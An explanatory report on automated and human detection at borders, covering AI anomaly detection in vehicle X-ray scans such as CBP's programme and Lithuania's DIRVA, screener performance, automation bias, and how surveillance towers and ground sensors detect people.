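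Someone also has to label the images by matching each one to what officers found and marking where it was. Sunil Madhugiri, CBP's chief technology officer, told the panel that labelling had been the hardest part of the work. CBP's scanners add to the difficulty because they cannot attach an officer's decision to the image.

One answer is for countries to pool their scans. Since November 2022, customs administrations from the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands have been working on ways to share labelled scans, especially those from seizures. According to Dutch Customs, they had to work out how secret each country considers these scans, how to transfer them safely, and how to convert them to a common format.

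Developers can also make synthetic examples by adding an image of a package to a scan of a harmless vehicle. This is fairly simple for transmission images because, under the attenuation law, when X-rays pass through two objects in turn, the shares that get through multiply. If a seat lets through 20% of the beam at some point and the package would let through 70%, the pixel in the combined image should show 14%. The developer repeats the calculation across the package and adjusts the grain to suit the weaker signal. Developers can add one package image to thousands of car scans at different angles and positions.

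A network trained on synthetic images may learn to detect the editing instead of the drugs if the inserted packages have slightly sharper edges or less grain than their surroundings. It would then do very well on synthetic tests but poorly on scans of real smugglers. The multiplication rule also does not hold for backscatter images, where an object in front can hide whatever is behind it. Developers therefore need some real or staged scans for the final test, even if most of the training images are synthetic.

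### When the scanner or the traffic changes

An algorithm can lose accuracy on a new scanner even if its code stays the same. The new scanner may use a different beam energy, viewing angle or pixel size, so the same car produces a different image. An algorithm that has only processed images from one manufacturer's portals may flag harmless parts in images from another's, or miss packages it would have found before. CBP owns scanners of different makes and beam types, so it would need to test an algorithm on each kind.

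The vehicles crossing a border also change over time. An anomaly detector trained mostly on petrol cars might flag the large battery under an electric car's floor as a suspicious load. Smugglers deliberately change their methods. The Congressional Research Service noted reports that trafficking networks may wrap packages in carbon paper and foil to conceal them from basic X-ray detection.

Officers easily notice a rise in false alarms because they have more flags to deal with, but a fall in the hit rate produces fewer flags and no complaints. To detect this, an agency has to keep searching some unflagged vehicles at random or occasionally drive test packages through the portal.

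### Published accuracy

In June 2026, scientists led by a team at Macquarie University in Australia published a system that finds trafficked marine wildlife in luggage, according to Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026). They made nearly 300 scans of seized specimens, which they wrapped in clothes or tin or put inside toys, as smugglers do. In these controlled conditions, the system detected 95% of shark fins, 96% of seahorses and 86% of sea cucumbers.

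The study also reported an overall accuracy of 92%. This figure is the average of the three detection rates, so it probably describes only the hit rate. The researchers listed false positives among the system's limitations, but Xinhua gives no false-positive rate. Without one, an airport cannot tell how many ordinary suitcases its staff would have to open.

The hit rates are less certain than they look. Even if all 300 scans had been used for testing, 100 for each product, 95 detections out of 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. The team also used some of the scans for training, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

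The more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the hiding places. Vanessa Pirotta, the lead author, said they could only imitate trafficking methods already detected. Smugglers who have never been caught may use methods missing from both the training and the test scans, and the hit rate against them could be much lower. The success rate for suitcases is also a poor guide to the rate for trucks, because luggage scanners build a three-dimensional image that separates objects that would overlap in the flat image from a vehicle portal.

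*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning* compares ten detectors on six public sets of X-ray images. The comparison is useful to developers because every detector is tested on the same images. The paper's main measure, mean average precision, combines the share of real targets that a detector finds with the share of the boxes it draws that are correct. In the more lenient version, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

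Mean average precision is a poor guide to performance at a border because it depends on how common the targets are in the test set, and prohibited items are usually far more common in public test sets than in real luggage.

Commercial figures are even harder to assess. In a study of weapon detection in baggage and parcels, the EU Global Threats programme (2026) found that many vendors make great claims for their software but that these have been difficult to verify independently. A border agency would need hit and false-alarm rates from its own scanners and traffic, which none of this work supplies.

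### DIRVA in Lithuania

*Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes DIRVA, an algorithm that Lithuanian Customs uses on scans of trucks and railway wagons, many of them arriving from Russia and Belarus. When all border posts are open, analysts at customs headquarters receive about 1,000 scans a day. They have up to 30 minutes to check a train, which can have 60 wagons, or about 30 seconds per wagon. Before DIRVA, they spent some of that time matching wagons to declarations by hand and deciding whether each image was good enough to use.

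DIRVA does much of its work before it looks for contraband. When a scan of a wagon arrives, the system opens a case and checks the image quality. If the image is unusable, the system reports why, and an analyst decides whether to order another scan. DIRVA then identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of railway wagon as well as road vehicles such as trucks. It selects an algorithm suited to that type, because contents that are normal in a tank wagon would be very strange in a boxcar.

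Next, the system reads the wagon number from the images. If it has images of both sides, it compares the two readings. It uses the number to find the customs declaration and checks the match against the date of the scan. A mistake at this step could lead officers to open the wrong wagon and let the suspicious one through.

DIRVA then examines the X-ray image for anomalies and suspicious objects. It gives the wagon a risk score as a percentage and draws a box around any possible undeclared item. It ranks the wagons so that analysts can start with the riskiest. An analyst decides whether officers should physically inspect a wagon, and the officers' findings go back into the system. DIRVA also stores the algorithm's outputs and the analysts' actions, so customs can later compare the score, the analyst's decision and the contents of the wagon.

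Inspection results are useful for retraining the algorithm, but they come only from wagons that officers opened. Suppose that ten wagons in 1,000 carry contraband, and that officers inspect the 50 with the highest scores and find six of the ten. Customs will have a record that 12% of inspected wagons contained contraband, but no record of the four that officers missed. If developers then treat every uninspected wagon as harmless, they will train the next version to ignore wagons like those four. Inspecting a small random sample of low-scoring wagons would reduce this problem and help customs estimate what share of contraband wagons the system catches.

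DIRVA took about two years to develop and introduce, and cost about €2.2 million, including tax, warranty and maintenance. Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report* lists it as a completed project and says the agency was among the first in Europe to use artificial intelligence to inspect rail freight. The report gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the system, and none appears to be public. The relevant performance indicator is the number of new data analysis methods customs introduced for risk management, and customs met its target of two.

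Seizure totals cannot show how well an algorithm reads scans. Criminal intelligence led to 81% of the cigarette smuggling cases that Lithuanian customs detected in 2025, so better image analysis might barely change the total. Traffic also fell that year, as Lithuania closed or restricted crossings. About 583,000 road vehicles crossed its borders with Russia and Belarus, down from 790,000 in 2024. Customs X-rayed about 102,000 road vehicles and 77,000 rail wagons, or roughly 490 a day in total, half the number that analysts would face with every post open.

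DIRVA will soon have to work with new equipment as well, because Lithuanian Customs planned to start using new X-ray systems at the Stasylos and Kybartai border checkpoints in 2026. Comparing DIRVA's scores before and after the change would be a good test of how well it adapts to a different scanner.

### CBP's programme

CBP was planning similar software by 2022. A privacy document from that year, described in FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*, set out a pilot for 2023 and 2024. CBP would give companies access to about a million images of cars and commercial trucks, and the companies would develop their algorithms in a secure environment separate from CBP's working systems. The first planned task was to determine whether a truck or trailer was empty, and CBP could add others during the pilot.

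In 2023, CBP awarded three contracts to develop anomaly detection algorithms and a fourth for an independent review of systems and design. Pangiam, which BigBear.ai later bought, won some of the development work. Another office in CBP's parent department awarded two contracts for algorithms to detect nuclear and radiological threats in scans. Officials told GAO that these algorithms could work alongside the anomaly detectors. GAO's audit gives no accuracy figures for any of the algorithms, and no results from the independent review appear to be public.

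Official accounts conflict on whether CBP has put any of this software into regular use. At the December 2024 panel, Sabatino said "a couple of business use cases" were already deployed and producing great results. Madhugiri also said CBP was deploying some models. But a CBP spokesperson told FedScoop, probably in 2025, that the agency was still training algorithms to move them from testing to "operational readiness". In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the technology "has not been implemented", and GAO wrote only that CBP "has explored" it.

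The two sides most likely meant different things. Sabatino said the first uses were "not the complex ones" and mentioned homogeneous loads, meaning trailers full of one product. Madhugiri called them smaller and simpler models. The Congressional Research Service described software that would search scans for anomalies in general and decide which images officers should see first. CBP could have been running a few narrow checks at some ports while the general tool remained in testing. "Deployed" could also have meant a trial with live images. It is unclear from public sources which explanation is right, but neither would mean that CBP had a general anomaly detector in routine use by late 2025.

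CBP was still looking for such tools the following spring. On April 30, 2026, it asked companies for information about algorithms that could help officers read scans faster, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The agency said that the volume of images was outpacing its capacity to analyse them. It wanted software that could:

- detect anomalies and modifications to vehicles;
- check images against manifests;
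- identify drugs, weapons and currency;
- highlight suspicious areas and assign risk scores.

In the request, CBP sought separate algorithms that would fit into its own systems, rather than a complete platform from one supplier. This matches what Madhugiri had told the 2024 panel about wanting an open design in which CBP could swap one company's model for another's. The request also suggests that the 2023 contracts had not yet given CBP everything it needed. A request for information does not commit an agency to buying anything. CBP said that officers would remain part of the process.

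*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Schweikert, 2026) proposed a pilot of an anomaly detection algorithm at Arizona's land ports and would have required CBP to report some of the missing figures to lawmakers. Schweikert, a House member from Arizona, submitted it in June to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may vote on. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted it.

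Under the amendment, CBP would report to Congress on the algorithm's "probability of accurate detection", its false-alarm rate and its costs, where practicable. The first report would be due within 180 days of the pilot's start. The amendment does not specify a method for measuring detection. If CBP searched only flagged vehicles, it would not find out what the algorithm had missed.

The timetable is also flawed, because the amendment sets the same date, two years after enactment, as both the deadline for CBP to start the pilot and the day the pilot ends. CBP could meet the deadline by starting the pilot on the day it expires, with no data to report.

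## How well do people read X-ray images, alone and with automated help?

An officer in CBP's scanning lanes still has to find the package in the X-ray image. Most research on how well people do this comes from airports, where security screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in cabin bags. Far fewer studies have used customs officers or cargo images.

### Searching an image

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A screener therefore looks at one small area of an image after another, judges whether anything there is suspicious, and at some point stops and calls the image clear. Screeners miss some targets because they never look at them, and others because they don't recognise what they are looking at.

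Objects in an X-ray image are hard to recognise because they overlap and lie at odd angles. A knife seen end-on, for example, appears as a short dark line. Practice helps, but mainly with familiar objects. In one experiment, people searched X-rayed bags for knives over five sessions. They got better at recognising knives but not at scanning the bags, and they did worse when the knives had unfamiliar shapes.

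Airports test their screeners by sending people through with real prohibited items in their bags. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that screeners at one European airport found 79.5% of the items in 1,194 of these covert tests. No comparable public figure exists for officers reading vehicle scans.

### Why people miss rare targets

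People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained a tool, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

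Wolfe and other colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they were right. The fifth was like the first three. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block, and did better in the fifth than in the first three. The frequent threats in the fourth block may have helped, but everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

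Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for a low hit rate: the person may be bad at telling targets from harmless objects, or may demand a lot of evidence before calling something a target. The usual measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

where h and f are the hit and false-alarm rates, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(84%) is 1, z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is −1 and z(2.3%) is −2.

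Suppose a screener has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If threats become rare and the screener grows more reluctant to flag bags, the hit rate might fall to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2.3%. Sensitivity is still 2, so the screener can distinguish threats as well as before, but the criterion has risen to 1 and the screener now misses half of them.

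In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 experimental comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The shift was no smaller in professionals than in novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

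When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They may miss other targets because they answer too quickly. In one laboratory experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught mistakes of this kind. But most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

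Becoming stricter is partly a sensible response. To minimise expected harm, an officer should refer a vehicle only if

evidence ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a needless search / cost of a miss)

The evidence ratio is how many times likelier the X-ray image would be if the vehicle carried contraband than if it did not. Suppose that missing contraband and searching a vehicle needlessly are equally bad. If half the vehicles carry contraband, the ratio has to exceed 1 to justify a search. If one in 10,000 does, it has to exceed 9,999. A much lower ratio is enough if a miss is much worse than a needless search.

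People don't seem to set their criterion deliberately. In one experiment, Buser told screeners how common threats would be, but their criterion shifted only as they experienced that frequency over the first 20 minutes. An officer's criterion may therefore settle at a level that managers did not choose.

Feedback affects that level. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Border officers probably get less feedback than that. They may hear that a car they referred was harmless, but will almost never hear about a smuggler who got through.

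Few experiments have tested targets as rare as those at a border. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of images. CBP's passenger portals produced about one seizure per 127,000 scans, so an officer who read 400 scans a shift would work more than 300 shifts, on average, between seizures. The closest evidence comes from the smartphone game Airport Scanner. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of rounds and found that players were very bad at finding the rarest items. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

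### Attention over a shift

In classic experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, people start to miss more signals after 15 to 20 minutes. European rules let airport screeners read X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or do another job at the checkpoint. Buser, citing an airport security expert, reports that this limit probably comes from those experiments.

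X-ray screening differs from many vigilance experiments, in which the signal appears so briefly that a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. A medical or security image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners read images for an hour on two occasions. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group became worse at distinguishing threats from harmless objects. The breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners without them reported more distress.

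The researchers then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. The screeners read about 250,000 real images, over 6,000 of which had a fictional threat inserted. They found a smaller share of these threats as a session went on, but only when they were reading images quickly. They also spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags to be searched as sessions went on. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, with sessions of up to 30 minutes, found that detection fell by two percentage points, and only among screeners reading more than 5.4 images a minute.

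Buser suggests airports could consider extending sessions to 30–40 minutes. The field trial is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. Their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the data for the later minutes come mostly from people who still felt able to continue.

These results suggest that, for border officers, work pace matters at least as much as session length. Staff in a command centre cannot choose their pace freely, because each finding has to reach the booth in time. Lithuanian analysts have about 30 seconds per railway wagon, which is only two images a minute, but a wagon contains far more to search than a cabin bag.

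### Fictional threats in real images

The inserted images in Buser's field trial came from threat image projection, which many airports use to test and train screeners. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. After the screener responds, the software records whether they flagged the threat and shows a message that it was fictional.

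Threat projection also makes targets more common, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. If one car in 10,000 carried contraband and software inserted an image of a package into 3% of scans, the officer would see a target about 300 times as often.

A screener's score is only meaningful after many insertions. With a true hit rate of 80% and 100 inserted threats, chance gives the score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners over four years. To estimate reliability, meaning how consistently the scores rank screeners, they split each person's results in half and compared the halves. About 100 insertions per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of who may need help. If a low score leads to compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend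 at least 0.8.

A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when there are k times as many insertions:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the insertions from 100 to 200 raises reliability (r) from 0.7 to 0.82. The number needed to reach 0.7 can also increase over time. At this airport, it was 92 in the first six months and 205 in the last six. The average hit rate had risen, probably because screeners were learning the stored images, and this left less difference between good and poor performers. Buser recommends regularly replacing some of the images.

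Screeners who found more fictional threats also found more real items in covert tests, so threat projection measures something useful. But their hit rate was higher on the fictional threats than in the covert tests. An earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes be spotting the editing, as a neural network can when developers train it on synthetic images. The threat projection score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

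The same method could give a border agency an estimate of its officers' hit rate, which it cannot get from seizures. Researchers have inserted cigarettes, weapons and imitation drugs into cargo scans in an experiment. In a live vehicle lane, the software would have to reveal that an item had been inserted before the booth officer acted on it. CBP would also need to record each officer's decision with the image, which its scanners cannot do.

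### Frames that help and frames that mislead

Some airports use software that draws a frame around possible explosives in X-ray images of bags. A screener then either decides whether each alarm is correct or sends every framed bag for a search. Modern systems that use several X-ray views mark 75–90% of explosives and raise alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags.

Screeners can misuse such an aid in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the machine's output without enough checking, such as searching an image less carefully because the software has marked nothing. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones.

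Adrian Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland has tested professional screeners with and without automated aids. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners simulated explosives detectors of varying quality. The aids helped little with threats that screeners could already find, but a good aid helped a lot with difficult ones. When the aid had a false-alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for difficult threats. The researchers concluded that screeners need clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct.

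In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) hid simulated bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices and tested 100 screeners in three groups. One group worked without an aid and saw the devices in separate trays. The other two groups had an aid that highlighted 75% of the bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. One of them saw the devices in trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags.

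When the devices were in trays, the aid helped screeners find more bombs. When the devices were in bags, screeners ignored many of the aid's alarms and missed many bombs. Only about 27% of the alarms were correct, because bombs appeared in 4% of the images. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the aid had not marked, which the researchers attributed to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. The result for unmarked bombs is based on a small number of images, since each screener saw only four such bombs.

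A frame can also draw attention to the wrong part of an image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The aid put a red frame around 75% of the bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 7%. One group had false alarms only on harmless bags, another had them only on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third had a mixture. Everyone had up to 15 seconds per image.

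All three groups found 90–93% of the bombs, well above the aid's own 75%. But the groups with misplaced frames missed more of the knives, by about eight percentage points. Misplaced frames appeared on at most half of the knife images, so if they caused the whole difference, they lowered detection on those images by at least 16 points. The groups did not differ reliably in speed or in how often they flagged harmless bags. Every group had an aid, so the experiment cannot show how much the frames improved bomb detection.

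### Customs officers and cargo

An experiment with 67 Dutch and Swiss customs employees found a similar problem in cargo scans. Sterchi and Visser (2017), in *Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning*, compared a group with an automated aid, a group with only training, and a group with neither. The training consisted of two 15-minute simulator sessions a week for four months.

The aid's red frames marked 75% of the illicit goods and also appeared on 25% of the harmless images. A quarter of the images contained illicit goods, so half of the alarms were correct. Experts had placed the frames by hand because the real algorithms were still in development.

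When the frames marked cigarettes, weapons and drugs in the freight, employees found more of them without raising more false alarms. The frames helped most with guns, which were small and easy to overlook. They helped about as much before training as after it, and training also raised the hit rate. Open Access Government (2016) describes an earlier study by Michel and colleagues in which cargo screeners also improved after weekly computer-based training.

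In another part of the experiment, the frames marked only anomalies in the container's structure, such as its walls and floor. Employees with this aid found more of the goods hidden in the structure but missed more of those in the freight, probably because the frames drew their attention away from the freight.

This result matters for narrow algorithms like the ones CBP has described. If software checks only whether a trailer is empty, an officer may look less carefully at the cab and tyres. The experiment was small, with 67 participants spread over three groups and two agencies, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

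### When the combination beats either one alone

People and software can complement each other if they miss different things. Suppose an inspector misses 10% of threats and a detection program misses 4%. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.4% of threats will get past both. Rejecting everything that either of them flags would catch nearly all the threats, but it would also reject every harmless item that either flags by mistake.

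When a person makes the final decision, the combined hit rate is

combined hit rate = H*a* + (1 − H)*u*

where H is the share of targets the aid marks, *a* is the share of marked targets that the person then flags, and *u* is the share of unmarked targets that the person finds. The cry-wolf effect lowers *a*, and automation bias lowers *u*.

The table uses invented figures for an aid that marks 75% of targets and an officer who finds 80% without help.

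| Officer's behaviour | *a* | *u* | Combined hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as if there were no aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts every correct alarm and searches as carefully as before | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Ignores one correct alarm in ten | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Accepts every correct alarm but searches unmarked images less carefully | 100% | 40% | 85% |
| Ignores one correct alarm in ten and searches unmarked images less carefully | 90% | 40% | 78% |

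In the last row, the officer does worse with the aid than without it. The result would be worse still if the officer ignored half of the correct alarms, as screeners did with difficult targets in the 2020 experiment. The combined hit rate could then be at most 62.5%, below the 75% that the aid would achieve if every alarm led to a search.

Schwaninger's group recommends that airports search every bag the software flags, and that screeners still look for threats the software has missed. In two earlier experiments at international airports, the group found that automatically sending flagged bags for a search led to better detection than letting screeners overrule the alarms, but also to slightly more false alarms. Less experienced screeners gained more from the aid than experienced ones, who found most of the complete bombs without it.

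### From bags to vehicles

Automatic referral would be much harder to adopt at a land port. CBP is aiming for about 29 million passenger-vehicle scans a year. At that volume, software with the 7% false-alarm rate of the 2025 experiment would send about two million harmless cars to secondary inspection, compared with about 28,000 referrals in fiscal 2024. Unloading a truck can also take hours, while searching a bag takes minutes.

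If officers can instead dismiss alarms, the cry-wolf effect is likely to be stronger than at an airport checkpoint. In the 2025 experiment, 60% of the alarms on each screener's images were correct. If one car in 10,000 carried contraband, the same aid would be correct about once in 930 alarms. For half its alarms to be correct, it could raise only one false alarm for every 13,000 or so harmless cars. None of these experiments tested how people respond when nearly every alarm is false. Officers who use radiation monitors already face this situation, but their normal procedure is to send the vehicle to secondary inspection, so they have less freedom to ignore an alarm.

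Vehicle scans also look different from airport bag scans. Guns and knives have recognisable shapes, while a package of drugs can have almost any shape. A truck scan covers a much larger area than a bag scan and often shows it from only one angle. But vehicles of the same model have the same structure, so an officer who knows what a normal door panel looks like may notice a change without recognising what is inside. Airport hit rates are therefore a poor guide to what share of packages officers find in vehicles, though the low-prevalence effect probably occurs there too, and misplaced frames probably still draw officers' attention.

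Better software would reduce false alarms but could make automation bias worse, because people check less when an aid rarely misses anything. This may not matter much for targets that the software detects reliably. If it marks 95% of them and the officer flags every marked target, the combined hit rate is at least 95%, even if the officer misses all the others. But if smugglers use a hiding place that the software cannot recognise, H is zero and the combined hit rate is *u*, so detection depends entirely on how carefully the officer searches unmarked images.

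## How do surveillance towers and ground sensors detect people?

The Border Patrol's towers and ground sensors first have to detect that somebody is there, often at night and miles from the nearest agent, whereas an officer reading a vehicle scan already knows there is a vehicle to examine.

### From a radar echo to a patrol

CBP's autonomous surveillance towers start by using radar to sense moving objects, according to ExecutiveGov. The radar sends out radio waves, and anything moving towards or away from the tower reflects them at a slightly different frequency. The change is

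Δf = 2v / λ

where v is the object's speed along the line to the tower and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a person walking straight towards the tower at 1.5 metres per second shifts the echo by 100 hertz. Rocks and fence posts don't shift it at all, so software can discard them. But branches moving in the wind do shift it, and a person walking across the radar's line of sight barely does, so false detections and misses can begin at this first step.

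A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the waves spread on the way to the object and again on the way back. At eight miles, a walker's echo is about 1/4,000 as strong as at one mile. General Dynamics says its newest towers have detected and identified objects up to eight miles away in tests, according to FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*, though the range depends on the terrain.

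Next, software turns a camera towards the source of the echo. The radar can cover a wide area, but a camera zoomed in far enough to identify a person miles away might cover only one of the 360 degrees around it. At night, a thermal camera picks up body heat instead.

A neural network on the tower then classifies the object as, for example, a person, an animal or a vehicle. Other software tracks the object by predicting its next position and treating the new detection nearest that position as the same object. Without tracking, one walker could set off a new alert with every sweep of the radar. If the walker disappears behind a hill for a few minutes, the software may lose the track and later report the same walker as a second person.

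When the system classifies the object as something of interest to the Border Patrol, the tower sends an alert. An agent looks at the picture, which may show a smuggler, a rancher or a cow that the system has misclassified, and decides whether to send a patrol. The agent can keep updating the patrol on the person's position while the tower tracks that person.

The agent decides how to respond to each alert but gets no alert when the software misses a person or labels one as an animal. In those cases the tower has the same effect as software that clears scans without an officer's review.

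### Watched cameras and buried sensors

On older camera towers, someone has to watch the video to detect people. The Border Patrol installed its oldest remote video systems between 1998 and 2002, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit of security on the Canadian border. Officials told the auditors that they liked these systems least for this reason.

A crossing goes unnoticed if nobody is looking at the right screen. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2005) describes one site where a single dispatcher handled radio calls, sensor alerts and 32 cameras, using three keyboards to steer the cameras. Watching empty land is also dull. In 2006 Texas spent $5 million on border cameras that anyone could watch online, but visits to the website fell steadily, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch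 towers set to proliferate along the border*.

Ground sensors detect movement well but reveal little about its cause. A seismic sensor responds to vibration from footsteps or wheels, a magnetic sensor to passing metal, and a passive infrared sensor to the heat of a passing body. The simplest ones send only a radio alert when something sets them off.

Agents can estimate speed and direction from a row of sensors. If two sensors 120 metres apart go off 80 seconds apart, whatever passed was probably moving at 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace, and the order of the signals gives its direction. It could still have been a deer rather than a person. About 60% of the ground sensors on the Canadian border now also send photographs or video, so staff can often check the cause without going there. That border had nearly 5,000 ground sensors in September 2024 but only three autonomous towers.

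*Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that CBP is also burying fibre-optic cables that sense movement, and that software analyses their signals. Such systems generally send laser pulses down the cable and measure the faint light that the glass scatters back. Footsteps disturb the glass and change that light, and the time it takes to return shows where the disturbance occurred. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass, so a signal from 10 km along the cable returns after 100 microseconds. One cable can therefore replace a long row of separate sensors, but it detects only vibration.

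Combining a sensor that detects with a camera that identifies is an old idea. In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that a camera would turn automatically towards any ground sensor that went off. In tests, the cameras did not consistently point at the right place, and the system could not handle several nearby sensors going off in quick succession. Dispatchers were still steering the cameras by hand in 2005. Autonomous towers now steer their cameras automatically, using radar instead of buried sensors.

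### Sending an alert instead of video

A camera monitored by a person has to send video all day, even when nothing happens. At 4 megabits per second, that is about 43 gigabytes a day. A tower that classifies objects itself can instead send alerts, each with a still picture and a location. If each alert is 200 kilobytes, 100 alerts a day total 20 megabytes, about 2,000 times less.

Towers that transmit less data can operate where there is no fast connection. Older towers often need a chain of microwave relays, each in sight of the next. Defense One reported that General Dynamics' new design can use satellite links because it does not have to transmit full-quality video.

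Seven of the Border Patrol's eight sectors on the Canadian border told GAO that poor cellular service limited where they could place imaging sensors or delayed the images those sensors sent.

Sending only flagged footage also makes it harder to measure how many people the software misses, because the agency has no video of them unless the tower stores the unflagged footage.

### False alarms and late arrivals

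The best public figures on false alarms are for ground sensors and come from the inspector general's 2005 review. Investigators analysed every sensor alert that six Border Patrol sectors recorded during five 24-hour periods that spring.

| Result of sensor alerts | Three sectors, Mexican border | Three sectors, Canadian border |
|---|---|---|
| Total alerts | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Cause never established | 62% | 7% |
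| Harmless cause or sensor fault | 34% | 92% |
| Illegal activity, no arrest | 3% | under 1% |
| Arrest | 252 alerts (under 1%) | 5 alerts (under 1%) |

The review concluded that more than 90% of responses to sensor alerts were false alarms, excluding alerts whose cause agents never established. On the Mexican border, about 8% of the explained alerts involved illegal activity. If the unexplained alerts were similar, the sensors' positive predictive value was also about 8%. It would be 4% if all the unexplained alerts were harmless and 66% if all of them involved illegal activity. The inspector general thought that only a small share of the unexplained alerts were real crossings.

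Most of the false alarms came from sources such as local traffic, trains and animals. As with radiation monitors, the equipment had usually detected something real, but an agent still had to go and check.

Arrests followed 57% of the 155 sightings that camera operators recorded on the Mexican border. This was a far higher rate than for the sensors, but the operators recorded a sighting only after deciding that it looked suspicious, whereas the sensors recorded everything. Reports from agents, residents and other sources led to 382 arrest records, more than the sensors and cameras combined.

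The review is over 20 years old, and few sensors could take pictures then, so its percentages are a poor guide to current equipment. The problem behind the 62% is more lasting. Those alerts went unexplained because the dispatcher could not pass them on in time, no agent was free, or the agent took too long to arrive. Each of the three Mexican-border sectors received an alert every 44 seconds on average, compared with one every ten minutes on the Canadian border.

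An alert loses value quickly if nobody can respond. Someone walking at three miles an hour could be anywhere within 1.5 miles of the sensor after half an hour, an area of about seven square miles. After an hour, the area grows to about 28 square miles. If a tower keeps tracking the person, there is much less ground to search, but a patrol still has to arrive before the person reaches a road and gets into a car.

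A simple model shows how much the response matters:

chance of interception = c × a × h × r

The chance of intercepting a crosser is c × a × h × r, where c is the share of crossers who pass within range, a is the share of the time that the equipment works, h is its hit rate, and r is the share of detected crossers whom agents reach in time. If these are 80%, 94%, 90% and 40%, the chance is 27%. A perfect hit rate would raise it only to 30%, while reaching 60% of detected crossers in time would raise it to 41%. People who know where a tower stands may also walk around it, which lowers c.

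### Person, animal, vehicle, smuggler

An agency can test whether a tower distinguishes people, animals and vehicles by sending volunteers, cattle and cars past it at known distances, by day and night and in different weather, and counting the missed detections and wrong labels. The tests need plenty of animals because even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones where animals far outnumber people. If 500 animals and five people pass a tower each day, and the software labels 2% of the animals as people, it will produce ten false alerts and at most five correct ones.

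Even perfect classification would not remove every false alarm, because a person detected near the border may be a hiker, a rancher or a Border Patrol agent rather than an illegal crosser. Some camera towers in Arizona stand close to residential neighbourhoods, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026), so an agent may have to dismiss many correct detections of residents.

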